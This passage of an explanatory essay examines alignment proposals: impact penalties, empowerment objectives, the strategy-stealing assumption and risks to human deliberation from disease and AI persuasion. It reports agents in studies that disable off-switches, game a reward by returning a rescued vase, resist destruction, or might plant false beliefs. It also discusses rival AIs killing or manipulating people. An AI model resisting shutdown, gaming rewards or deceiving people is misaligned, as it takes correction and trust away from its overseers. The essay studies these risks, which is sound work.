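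Small changes to the design made it fail. An agent that learned by trial and error, without planning ahead, still disabled the off-switch. To see why, suppose the only auxiliary function gives one point for every step on which the agent is running. At the paper's discount rate of 0.996, running forever is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is the difference, only 1 point. An agent that plans ahead can foresee that continued inaction leads to shutdown.

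Another version compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase had broken in the comparison world. A version that penalised only losses of ability disabled the off-switch, since escaping shutdown counts as a gain in ability.

This last failure is a problem for an AI that has to compete. The standard penalty applies when the agent gains abilities as well as when it loses them, so an agent that builds a power station for people is penalized for its new abilities even if nobody has lost anything. If designers remove the penalty for gains, the agent can gather resources freely but has less reason to accept shutdown. Attainable utility preservation is therefore better suited to protecting existing choices than to acquiring flexible influence.

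It also measures the AI's options when it should measure people's. Suppose an AI locks people out of a warehouse and keeps the key. The AI can still do everything it could do before, so its penalty may be zero, even though people have lost access to whatever was inside.

Krakovna and other colleagues took a related approach in 2020, rewarding an agent for staying able to complete tasks it might later receive. On its own, this reward would encourage the agent to interfere with people. For example, the agent would have a reason to stop someone from eating the last of the food, because that would make any later task involving the food impossible. The researchers therefore counted only tasks that would also have remained possible under a harmless baseline policy, such as doing nothing. But the measure still concerns what the agent can do, and a task the agent can complete is useful to people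 only if they can still assign it.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes the amount of caution less arbitrary. It lets designers replace the auxiliary rewards with any scoring functions they choose, and it adjusts λ while the system runs. The method comes with a mathematical guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes will occur in the long run. The guarantee is useful only if someone can recognise an undesirable outcome soon after it happens, and people cannot do that when the relevant judgment lies generations ahead.

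### Measuring what people can do

*Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions affect what happens next. Klyubin and colleagues defined it in 2005 as the largest amount of information that a sequence of actions can carry about the resulting state:

empowerment = the maximum of I(actions; later state) over all ways of choosing the actions

Empowerment is measured as mutual information, in bits. A person facing four doors to four different rooms has two bits of empowerment. If someone rearranges the building so that every door leads to the same room, she has none. An AI can try to increase a person's empowerment without knowing which room she wants.

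Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to coding assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a language model to complete only code that another model found predictable, and to stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often, although it made 38% fewer of them. On difficult problems, a simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with one that had received ordinary fine-tuning.

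These results are encouraging for competitiveness, because the assistant became more useful by leaving decisions to people. But the decisions were only a few lines of code away, and the programmer could see the result almost immediately, so the experiment does not test whether an AI can protect choices people will make in a century.

Increasing one person's options can also reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to organise their work. The researchers built grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes out of the user's way. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random, an assistant trained to empower the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in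 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions.

More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and the results varied widely with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same. This suggests that better objectives could help. The results also matter for a world in which each person or firm has its own aligned AI, because each AI could keep its own user's options open while steadily reducing everyone else's.

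Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to account for everyone. They criticise attainable utility preservation for taking the agent's perspective, and instead define one person's power by the goals that the person could attain:

power = log₂ of the sum over all possible goals g of C(g)²

C(g) is the chance that the person would attain g, discounted for delay and based on a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes. The recommended exponent, 2, gives more weight to reliable options. Ignoring delay, someone who can choose between two certain prizes has one bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different prizes among them, has zero bits. Each prize has a 1/2 chance if the person picks its toss, so the four squared chances of 1/4 add up to 1, whose logarithm is zero.

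Their objective combines people's power in a way that strongly protects those with the least. At one setting, if four people each have one bit of choice, no gain to three of them could make up for taking away the fourth person's bit. Unlike attainable utility preservation, the objective rewards an AI for gaining resources that people can use, so it suits the delegation scheme better.

Heitzig and Potham have so far tested their proposal only in theory. In their toy models, the AI would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible command. If people make mistakes 10% of the time and lose little by waiting, it would ask once. It would also make binding promises, because people can plan better if they know what it will do. It would usually let people pause it, but in most cases it would disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive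 people of its help. An AI that resists destruction because it expects to be useful is hard to correct if it is wrong about that. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them attain more goals.

Discounting is another problem for distant verdicts. At 1% a year, a goal that people are certain to reach in a thousand years has a C of about 0.00004. Designers can choose a lower rate, but at any rate near 1%, the AI would give almost all the weight to what people can do soon.

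The formula also gives every possible goal equal weight, so it may still prefer two car parks to a rainforest. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could learn which goals people actually have and weight them accordingly. That would help protect the rainforest, but the AI would again have to predict what people will want, and keeping options open was supposed to avoid the need for that.

### If later people choose badly

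The option-value formula assumes that the later decision-maker will choose the best option. If the decision in the forest example passes to someone who picks the better option with probability h and the worse one otherwise, the formula has to include the value of choosing badly. Always picking the worse option means clearing the forest if it turns out to be valuable and preserving it if it turns out to be worthless, which averages 100. Leaving the choice open is therefore worth 230h + 100(1 − h). A binding commitment to preserve the forest is worth 190, so leaving the choice open is better only if h is above about 69%.

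Better information does not solve this if the later decision-makers have bad aims, since people who enjoy cruelty could use it to be cruel more efficiently. Keeping options open may therefore help least in the futures that most need help. Suppose reflection succeeds 90% of the time in three-quarters of possible futures, but only 10% of the time in the remaining quarter, where the people in charge are ill-motivated. The average q is 0.7, well above a p of 0.3, so waiting looks like a good bet overall. Yet three-quarters of its failures occur in the bad quarter, where acting on today's guess would have been better. An AI that had spent a century gathering resources would also have given the people in charge there more power to do harm.

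Christiano and colleagues assume that the people involved are basically reasonable, which excludes the worst of these cases. Their comparison with life before AI also offers some reassurance, since the people who would decide today may be ill-motivated too. But the comparison is less reassuring if decent people hold power now and have reason to expect to lose it.

They also reply that future people can build all kinds of tools, including any AI that someone might have built in 2021, and can grow and change over many generations. If even these people cannot work out what to do, there is little hope that anyone can. This reply is persuasive about confusion and ignorance but not about malice, since better tools also help people with bad aims. The delegation chain offers some protection because each person can refuse to hand power to a successor they distrust, but it does not stop a cruel user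 from choosing cruel successors.

People could instead rule out a few of the worst outcomes now and leave everything else open. In the forest example, a permanent ban on clearing loses 40 if later people would have chosen well, but saves 90 if they would always have chosen badly. A ban on something no decent person would want, such as mass torture, would lose much less. But each ban is a goal written down today, with today's chance of error, and someone has to enforce it against later people who want to lift it.

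## Whether aligned AI can copy any rival's strategy

People lose little by waiting for far-future judgments if the strategy-stealing assumption holds. Under this assumption, whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses, a similarly sized group of humans can gain about as much flexible influence. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagines a world in which an unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%.

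The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, all one hundred parties are in the same position. Each can then expect a hundredth of the influence over the future, so humans together can expect to keep 99%.

The assumption covers how much influence people end up with, and leaves open whether they will be happy with the result. Christiano and colleagues use the name more broadly in footnote 75 of their 2021 report, to include people's willingness to wait. In the comments on Christiano's 2019 post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, said he thought people, himself included, were switching between a narrow claim about influence and a stronger claim that this much influence would lead to an acceptable outcome. The arguments below mostly concern the narrow claim.

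### The argument from game theory

The name comes from a proof technique that the mathematician John Nash invented in the 1940s for the board game Hex. Two players take turns claiming cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Suppose the second player had a strategy that was certain to win. The first player could open with any move, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if she had moved second. If the strategy ever called for the cell she already held, she could make another arbitrary move instead. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Since Hex cannot end in a draw, the first player must have a winning strategy.

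The proof works only if the game is symmetric, meaning both players have the same moves with the same results, and an extra move never hurts. It does not apply to chess, where a player is sometimes forced to make a move that weakens her position, or to modern Go, where the second player receives extra points. Even where the proof applies, it does not identify the winning strategy, which can be extremely hard to find.

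Competition between AIs meets neither condition. Many parties act at once, one side has people to feed and protect, and an extra move can start a war or expose a plan. The parties may also end up dividing influence instead of one side winning it all. Nash's argument shows only that a plan exists, but people in such a contest would need one they could carry out.

### What Taylor proved

Christiano takes the argument about 99 groups from Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher who studied *symmetric unit-sum games*. In these games, n players choose their actions at the same time and then divide a fixed total. If sᵢ is player i's share, then

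sᵢ ≥ 0 for every player, and s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1.

The shares can also depend on X, a fact about the world that the players may not know. The game is symmetric if players who swap actions also swap shares, which means nobody has a built-in advantage. A coalition is a set of players who act together, and its policy is a probability distribution over its members' actions.

One of Taylor's theorems shows how badly a minority can do. Suppose each of five players picks a number from 1 to 100, and those who pick the most popular number split the total. Three of them secretly agree on a random number. The other two have to guess it, so together they can expect at most 0.5% of the total. As the range of numbers grows, their expected share approaches zero. This means no general strategy can protect a minority, so her results offer no reassurance if unaligned AIs control most of the world's resources.

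Her other theorem is more encouraging. Let k be a whole number greater than 1. If a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players and knows its opponents' policies, it has a policy that gives it an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever X turns out to be.

To prove this, Taylor treats the opponents as a single coalition and divides the majority into k − 1 groups of the same size, with any leftover players acting arbitrarily. Each group independently chooses its actions with the same probabilities as the opponents. Because the game is symmetric, all k groups, including the opponents, expect equal shares, so the opponents can expect at most 1/k. Setting k to 100 gives the case in which humans keep 99%.

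A simple game shows why the majority has to know the opponents' policies. Three aligned AIs and one unaligned AI are looking for a mineral deposit that lies to the north or south. Each picks a direction, and those who pick correctly share the deposit equally. If nobody does, all four share it. Only the unaligned AI knows that the deposit is to the north.

| What the aligned AIs do | Their expected share | Unaligned AI's expected share |
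|---|---|---|
| Copy the unaligned AI and go north | 75% | 25% |
| Each toss a coin | 53% | 47% |
| All go south | 0% | 100% |

The aligned AIs can get their 75% without knowing where the deposit is, as long as they know what the unaligned AI will do. If they don't know this, the unaligned AI can expect to get nearly half the deposit, even though it is one of four players.

A real competitor would have good reason to hide its policy, and Taylor thought a small coalition might find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. But the majority need not be better coordinated than its opponents to copy them, because its groups act independently. She was more troubled that the best move in the real world depends on where each party is and what it owns, whereas "go north" means the same thing to every player in the game. To copy a rival, an AI would have to identify the rival's method for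 turning its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor did not know how to define that method.

A follow-up example showed that even a majority can lose. Five players each choose red or blue. Those who choose the more popular colour pay 1 each, and the others share the money. Two allies choose different colours. If the other three all choose blue, they lose 3 between them. If two choose blue and one chooses red, the blue players lose 2 and the red player gains 1.5, for a combined loss of 0.5. The three can do no better, even if they see the allies' choices first. Two of them can copy the allies, but then each pair gains 0.5 and the fifth player loses 1.

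The three players make up 60% of the group but receive at most 50% of the total when the payments are rescaled to add up to 1. This is consistent with Taylor's theorem, which guarantees a coalition only half the total until it contains two-thirds of the players. The shortfall is much smaller for large majorities. A coalition with 94.9% of the players can secure about 94.7% of the total.

### Why Christiano treats it as a default

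Christiano admits he has no clean argument for the assumption in the real world. He starts from the idea that the long-run future depends mainly on which outcomes are possible and on how much influence different values have. He thinks people today can do little to change what is possible, since their decisions might shift the settlement of space by only decades, a very short time by astronomical standards. Unless they cause extinction, they mostly affect how much influence different values have.

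At present, values gain influence largely because the people who hold them control resources, and strategies for acquiring resources are easy to copy. If an unaligned AI makes a fortune in business, an aligned AI could run a business the same way and pay the profits into a different account.

Other strategies are harder to copy. Someone might gain influence by working mainly with people who share their values. This works equally well for anyone whose values are at least as common, so a majority can copy a minority but not the reverse. A parliament's obscure rules might also favour one set of values. People with other values could not copy their opponents' manoeuvres there. They might be able to set up a different parliament, but Christiano is unsure whether that would be enough.

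*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an undated online essay, compares humanity to a hedge fund that has $1 million and accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. The fund could split the remaining $900,000 into nine funds of $100,000 and have each copy the competitor's strategy. On average, all ten funds would earn the same return, and the original owner would keep 90% of the money.

The plan fails if the competitor keeps its strategy secret, or if the owner knows the strategy but can't carry it out. For example, the strategy might involve training a machine-learning model when the owner has no competent engineers. The owner could still train the model with the competitor's exact code and data. The essay therefore suggests that research into how AI systems work internally could help people copy those systems' strategies.

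The essay also illustrates how small advantages compound, using two firms that start with $50 each. One triples its money every year while the other doubles it. After ten years, the slower firm has less than 2% of their combined wealth. A large majority could lose its lead in the same way, though more slowly. If humans start with 99% of all resources and their resources grow by 5% a year, a rival that starts with 1% and grows by 10% a year would catch up in about a century. But if the rival doubled its resources once and then grew at the same rate as everyone else, it would stay at about 2%.

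This difference matters because Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true. He considers it a good enough approximation for people to act on while they look for ways it could fail. That is reasonable if each failure reduces people's influence by a fixed share, but if a failure keeps their resources growing more slowly than a rival's, they could eventually lose almost all of it. Christiano points out, however, that a large majority does not have to rely on copying. It can stop a minority from doing something harmful, and in the example it would have decades to notice the problem.

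### Eleven ways it could fail

Christiano lists eleven possible failures:

1. People learn to build smart AI but not to align it.
2. Human values change from one generation to the next.
3. Institutions pursue agendas of their own.
4. Humans are physically fragile.
5. Rivals manipulate the people whose wishes guide an aligned AI.
6. Some values are easier to persuade people of than others.
7. Bargaining rewards parties who are willing to make threats.
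8. Some parties take risks that more cautious ones avoid.
9. AIs with simple, explicit values find it easier to join forces.
10. Much of humanity's influence comes through simulations of civilisations like ours.
11. People spend resources on things other than the long-run future.

He considers alignment failure the most important. If every smart AI ended up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for anyone who wanted paperclips and a useless one for everyone else. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues implies that better feedback alone cannot rule this out, but strategy stealing does not require certainty. A training method that usually produced an honest AI might leave people at only a small disadvantage if they could detect when it failed.

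Changing values have been the most obvious obstacle to strategy stealing in the past. Christiano imagines a sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future, who would have had little hope of getting later generations to carry them out. A noble who expected his descendants to be wiser and wanted them to decide for themselves would only have had to help civilisation avoid doing anything rash. The delegation chain similarly relies on later judgments that are expected to be wiser, so ordinary changes in values do it little harm. Christiano is more concerned about unfamiliar causes of change, such as genetic engineering.

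Institutions could create a problem similar to AI alignment. If organisations that pursue short-term metrics are more effective than others, society may end up pursuing those metrics even if few people want it to. Christiano thinks institutions are too weak for this to be as serious as AI alignment, at least in the medium term. He sees no reason why the assumption should fail in simulations, though he says he has little idea what the best strategies would be there.

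In the discussion, Wei Dai suggested that copying could also fail because the fastest way to acquire resources might involve running huge numbers of computer processes that can suffer. An aligned AI would refuse to do this, and a competitor might even choose the method because people would not copy it. Christiano replied that it was unclear whether this would be possible. If it were, refusing to use the digital workforce in the earlier example would be a lasting disadvantage.

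### Turning a rival's plan into a plan for people

An unaligned AI usually wants influence only as a means to some other goal. For example, an AI that wants paperclips plans how to make them, and acquires influence because it needs it to carry out that plan. Wei Dai asked how an aligned AI without such a goal could use the same plan.

Christiano answered that the aligned AI can find its rival's plan without observing it, by using the same procedure the rival used and the same facts about how to acquire influence. Wei Dai suggested "strategy matching" as a clearer name. Christiano's version avoids Taylor's requirement that the majority know its opponents' policies, but only if both sides have similar information. In the mineral game, an aligned AI with the same geological data as its rival would go north without copying anyone. If only the rival had the data, the aligned AI would still have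 to guess which way to go.

The aligned AI would look for a strategy that is good for its user. According to Christiano, even an AI that understood nothing about the user should do at least as well as one that looks for a strategy useful for many different long-term goals. Most of a paperclip maker's plan would be useful for many goals, because the paperclip maker needs energy, factories and protection from attack, all of which people could use. The last step, turning its resources into paperclips, is useless to people, but it doesn't help the paperclip maker gain influence either. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that people need to match only the strategies that increase a rival's power.

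Some of those strategies would leave people worse off. A paperclip-making AI might become more powerful by killing every human, but people could not gain influence that way. The essay suggests that people copy the AI's reasoning instead of its actions, and use that reasoning for human purposes. This might help them defend themselves, but defence could still take more resources than attack, even if both sides reason equally well.

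Wei Dai also worried about resources whose value people fail to recognise. These could include a strategic location, a good reputation or a technology that takes decades to develop. An AI that relies on its user to decide what is worth acquiring may lose to a rival that plans for itself. Christiano replied that a user who expects the rival's resources to be more useful would want their own AI to gather the same ones, and that an AI able to follow this argument would gather them.

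Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. A human player may see that the opponent is getting into a better position but not know how to respond. He could let his own chess program make every decision, but it would then play to win rather than follow his ideas about how to play.

Handing every decision to a chess engine is a good way to win at chess because the player knows exactly what he wants. An aligned AI has a harder task because "gain influence for people" is a much less precise goal than "checkmate the opponent". For example, the AI might gather plenty of resources for people but keep control of those resources itself.

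Christiano and Wei Dai also disagreed about which of its user's preferences the AI was supposed to act on. Christiano had earlier proposed AI systems that act on people's short-term preferences, partly so that people could correct them. Wei Dai thought Christiano interpreted these preferences narrowly when arguing that the systems would be safe, but broadly when arguing that they would be competitive. Helping someone arrange a meeting on Tuesday, for example, is safe but will not defeat a superhuman planner. Christiano said he meant something broader, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". The narrower systems were meant for intermediate stages of training. The final AI would learn from an even smarter one, whose estimates of what resources are worth would take into account everything unaligned AIs know.

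Christiano also explained that by "preferences" he meant what people would want after reflection. This definition helps an aligned AI compete, because the AI can pursue a resource whose value its user has not yet understood. But it could also make the AI harder to correct. Wei Dai asked what would happen if a user tried to switch off an AI that believed the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano acknowledged that people might on reflection prefer an AI that could not always be corrected. He suggested that designers might still want to make it always accept correction, in case it was wrong.

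That precaution seems sensible, but it puts the AI at a disadvantage. People who can always stop the AI can stop it even when it is right and they are wrong, and a rival has no such restriction. The size of the disadvantage depends on how often people intervene. An owner who checks once a year that she can still control her business gives up much less than one who insists on approving every purchase.

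### Assumption or research goal

Wei Dai objected to the word "assumption" too. In his view, Christiano was really proposing that researchers try to make strategy stealing possible. That would be a good plan only if it were not too hard and if the resulting influence would give people most of what they want. Otherwise, he thought, researchers might do better to gain enough of a lead to prevent unaligned AIs from arising, or to persuade governments to prevent them jointly.

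One of his examples was decisions that people might have to make before they had thought much. If certain opportunities disappear as an AI learns more, influence saved for later may come too late to use them. Another participant replied that only a few kinds of learning could have this effect, such as working out how to bargain with distant civilisations. An AI could presumably improve the cooling of its computers without losing any opportunities.

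Christiano explained that he had meant the phrase for arguments of the form "if strategy stealing works, this AI would lead to an acceptable outcome", and he agreed that the research goal needed a better name. Showing that people cannot copy a particular strategy today would disprove the assumption, but for the research goal it may just identify a problem to solve.

Other critics think the assumption is false in nearly every realistic case and not worth making. They argue that humans will be divided, bound by laws and customs, and unsure what they want, while an unaligned AI could use pandemics or food shortages against them. Making the assumption true would therefore require solving many other problems. They also point out that the assumption would be irrelevant if a single AI were far ahead of all the others or if every powerful AI were unaligned.

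These are strong objections to the claim that people can match *any* strategy, but the delegation scheme doesn't require that. People could lose some contests and still keep enough influence to carry out their far-future judgments. If they start with 99% of all resources and end with 80%, the scheme may still work even though the assumption was false. However, a single successful pandemic could end the scheme without taking any resources, so the average outcome is not enough to judge whether the scheme would work.

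Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on alignment research, accepted that humans would probably keep their share if they had solved alignment, controlled 99% of resources and were not fighting one another. He was less sure how the world would reach that position. He usually worried about disasters in which people failed to solve alignment but used powerful AI anyway, and he expected unaligned AIs to take most of the resources in those cases. He thought the 99% case could arise if AI improved gradually and people had mostly solved alignment, but someone still built an unaligned system by accident or on purpose.

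The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger uses "strategy stealing" to describe a property of an individual AI: it should be equally good at pursuing all the different things people might want. This property is sometimes called *value-neutrality*. He expects the first very capable AIs to be similar in how well they are aligned, so a contest between aligned and unaligned AIs is less central for him than for Christiano. But even if every AI tries to help its user, some users may get much better help than others.

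Suppose one company wants people to watch more videos and another wants children to become wiser. Because views are much easier to measure than wisdom, an AI trained on measurable results may serve the first company far better. Over time, that company could gain resources and influence at the other's expense, even though nobody has decided that videos are more important. A test for value-neutrality would compare how well the AI pursues each goal. Hubinger thinks such a test could also help researchers separate an AI's ability to plan from the goals it plans for.

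One reply is that an AI could avoid pushing too hard on the goals it understands until it has learned more about the others. This would protect the second company only if the AI recognised how much it was missing. The same critic doubts that anyone can cleanly separate an AI's abilities from its goals. It may not make sense to call an AI equally good at everything without specifying its environment, since a system excellent at trading shares may be hopeless at caring for children.

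An AI that only gathers flexible influence partly avoids this problem, because money and energy are easy to measure and useful to both companies. But the AI also has to keep people safe and reasonably happy while they reflect, and safety and happiness are harder to measure. Value-neutrality therefore matters to the delegation scheme from the start, before anyone reaches a verdict.

More recently, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has separated the assumption from the question of whether AI can be aligned. *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes between work, the values that direct it, and the things people value. When parents hire someone to guard their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. Carlsmith is confident that humans will eventually be unable to compete with AI at almost any job. Human values could still compete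 if capable AIs worked on their behalf.

Carlsmith argues that this might not be enough even if aligning those AIs took no extra resources, because some values are themselves a handicap. An AI that refuses to lie or steal has fewer strategies available than one willing to do both. A party that does not care whether its successors share its values can also save the resources others use to ensure that theirs do. He concludes that the assumption "may well be false in important ways".

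He distinguishes such handicaps from arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. Both sides in an arms race could gain by agreeing to spend less on weapons. But a party that wins because it has fewer scruples may have nothing to gain from giving up its advantage, so better communication alone would not solve the problem.

A member of the audience pointed out that the assumption could also fail in the other direction, with unaligned AIs at a disadvantage. Carlsmith doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale, noting that a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. Whether human values are a handicap may therefore depend on where the competition takes place, which a majority that acts early enough may be able to influence.

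## The burden of keeping living humans safe and unmanipulated

An aligned AI has another handicap, unrelated to scruples. Its goal depends on what certain people will decide, so those people have to stay alive and keep thinking. An AI built to make paperclips doesn't have this handicap, because its goal would still be defined if every human died.

Christiano attributes the difference to the length of each goal's description. "Do what this human wants" is a short description while the human is there, because the AI can watch her, ask her questions and learn from her corrections. Once she is gone, a full description would have to include everything about how she would have thought, and nobody knows how to write that down. His 2012 proposal avoided this problem by assuming a mathematical copy of a person's brain, but his later proposal has no such copy.

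An AI that lost the people guiding it could still act on its best guess about what they would want, because language models have learned a lot about human wishes from text. But nobody could tell it where the guess was wrong, and it could only predict the reflection that people would otherwise have carried out.

### Disease, food and air

A rival that cannot outproduce people might kill them instead. It could spread a disease or damage the ecosystems that provide food and breathable air. It might even kill people by accident, since a rival that does not breathe has less reason to limit poisonous fumes from its factories.

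Machines are also fragile, because an AI needs power stations, chip factories and cooling systems that people still do much of the work of running. A rival that killed everyone today would probably break down soon afterwards, but this dependence protects people only until robots can take over. The aligned AI needs the same infrastructure, so an attacker can defeat its side by attacking either the people or the machines. A rival can also hide copies of its goal and start again after a disaster, which people can't do.

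Researchers have studied disease more closely than any other threat. Esvelt (2026), in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, argues that vaccines and drugs work well against germs that evolve blindly but will fail against a competent attacker who can design around them. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, expect AI to help attackers faster than defenders, because design software may improve as quickly as computers do, while defenders have to manufacture and install physical equipment.

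*The four pillars*, a defence plan from October 2025, relies mostly on measures that work against any germ. People would have protective equipment such as respirators, buildings would have barriers and sterilisation, and monitoring would detect an outbreak early. Scientists would develop new medicines once they had identified the germ. A companion essay, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, explains that however many germs an attacker could design, each has to physically enter a human body. The essay attributes more than 95% of biological risk to attacks on people, less than 5% to attacks on agriculture and less than 1% to attacks on the environment. Those proportions might not hold for an AI attacker, which would not need crops.

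None of these assessments gives a total cost for protection. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose team at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy developed the plan, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that some of the defences could be "surprisingly affordable", at least as a stopgap before more expensive ones. His team thinks the whole plan could cut the risk of extinction from the worst biological catastrophes by at least half.

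RAND, a research institute, gives a sense of the physical scale of keeping people safe. For one scenario, it recommends cleaning the air in every vital workplace at a rate equal to replacing it 2.5 times an hour. If the air is well mixed, that removes about 92% of the airborne germs in an hour, though an infected person in the room keeps adding more. RAND also recommends daily genetic sequencing of wastewater at ten major international airports and of nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. It still wants researchers to answer basic questions about how well protective equipment works, so it is too early to estimate the total cost.

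Halving the risk may also be too little for people who plan to reflect for a very long time. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance each year of a biological catastrophe that ends human deliberation. Halving that chance to 0.1% still leaves a 10% chance within a century and a 63% chance within a thousand years. To reflect for that long, people would have to keep reducing the annual risk.

The AI could also keep a backup by storing preserved people, or detailed records of their brains, where a rival could not find them, and reviving them once it was safe. A hidden vault might need few resources, and it would give a rival less reason to attack, because killing the living would no longer erase the aligned AI's goal. But nobody yet knows how to revive a person from either kind of storage. If everyone were stored, nobody would be awake to supervise the AI, and the people it revived would have to rely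 on its account of what it had done. Storage could be a useful backup, but few people would accept it as a substitute for staying alive.

### Changing what people want

A rival can also leave people alive and change their minds. If it convinces the owner of an aligned AI to put her money into its project, her own AI will help her do so, and the rival doesn't need to break into the AI or outwit it. The rival can protect its own goal from the same treatment by never letting that goal depend on anyone's opinion.

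The delegation chain lets today's user choose not to delegate to a future version of herself who has spent all day talking to a rival's chatbot and wants to give everything away. This doesn't help if the rival has already persuaded today's user, who may then think the unpersuaded version is the one who has gone wrong.

AI systems are already very good at changing minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points further each kind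 of human persuader moved people than the non-political chat did, and how many points further the AI moved them than those human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
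| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they improved so little that the difference could have been due to chance.

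The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. Its average message was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached group disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

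In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. So the AI could change what people did with money, although the stakes were much lower than in a decision about who controls a company.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers recontacted people from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

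These results suggest two defences that would impose little burden. People could limit how much text a stranger's AI can send them and how fast. They could also require anyone making a large, irreversible transfer to confirm it several months later, when most of the effect of a single conversation should have worn off. However, an AI held to human speed still matched some of the best debaters in the world, and a rival could run millions of such conversations at once. The delay would also work only if the rival could not keep talking to the person during it.

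### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A rival might prefer to work slowly, through an assistant that people use every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by randomly dividing 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

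Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Even if the hidden effect kept accumulating at the same rate and never faded, it would take about 85 weeks to equal the effect of one open conversation.

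This gives defenders of human deliberation reason to worry less about stray remarks from an everyday assistant and more about long arguments on a single subject. But people can usually walk away from such arguments, which is why Velez and colleagues think survey experiments exaggerate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that the persuasive power seen in studies has carried over to the real world.

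A determined rival would have options that this chatbot lacked. It could raise the subject itself, continue for decades and target people who control a lot of resources. It could also pay people to listen, as the researchers in the other experiments did. If a few owners control most of what an aligned AI manages, a rival could attack the AI's goal by persuading those owners, without having to sway an electorate.

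### When some values are easier to argue for

Persuasion could shift influence even if nobody attacked anyone, so Christiano lists it as a separate failure of strategy stealing. People whose values are hard to argue for cannot copy the success of those whose values are easy to argue for, even if both have equally good AI systems.

Suppose 99% of people hold one set of values and 1% hold another. Each year, 2% of the majority convert to the minority's values, while only 1% of the minority convert the other way. The two groups will be the same size after about 45 years, and the original minority will eventually level off at two-thirds of the population. That final share depends only on the two conversion rates, not on how large each group was at the start.

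This may be what should happen if the minority's values are better and people are recognising it. But there is a risk that values could spread because they suit a short conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a similar risk with factual beliefs in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had AI systems that were allowed to lie argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Across 3,996 Americans, the AI could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories, and truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the AI as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy.

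But the researchers also found that later corrections could reverse the false beliefs, and that an instruction to use only accurate information made the AI much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. If everyone's AI had to be accurate, false claims would lose much of their advantage. An accuracy requirement would help less with values, since an AI can argue for almost any value by choosing which true facts to mention.

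### Ways to protect deliberation

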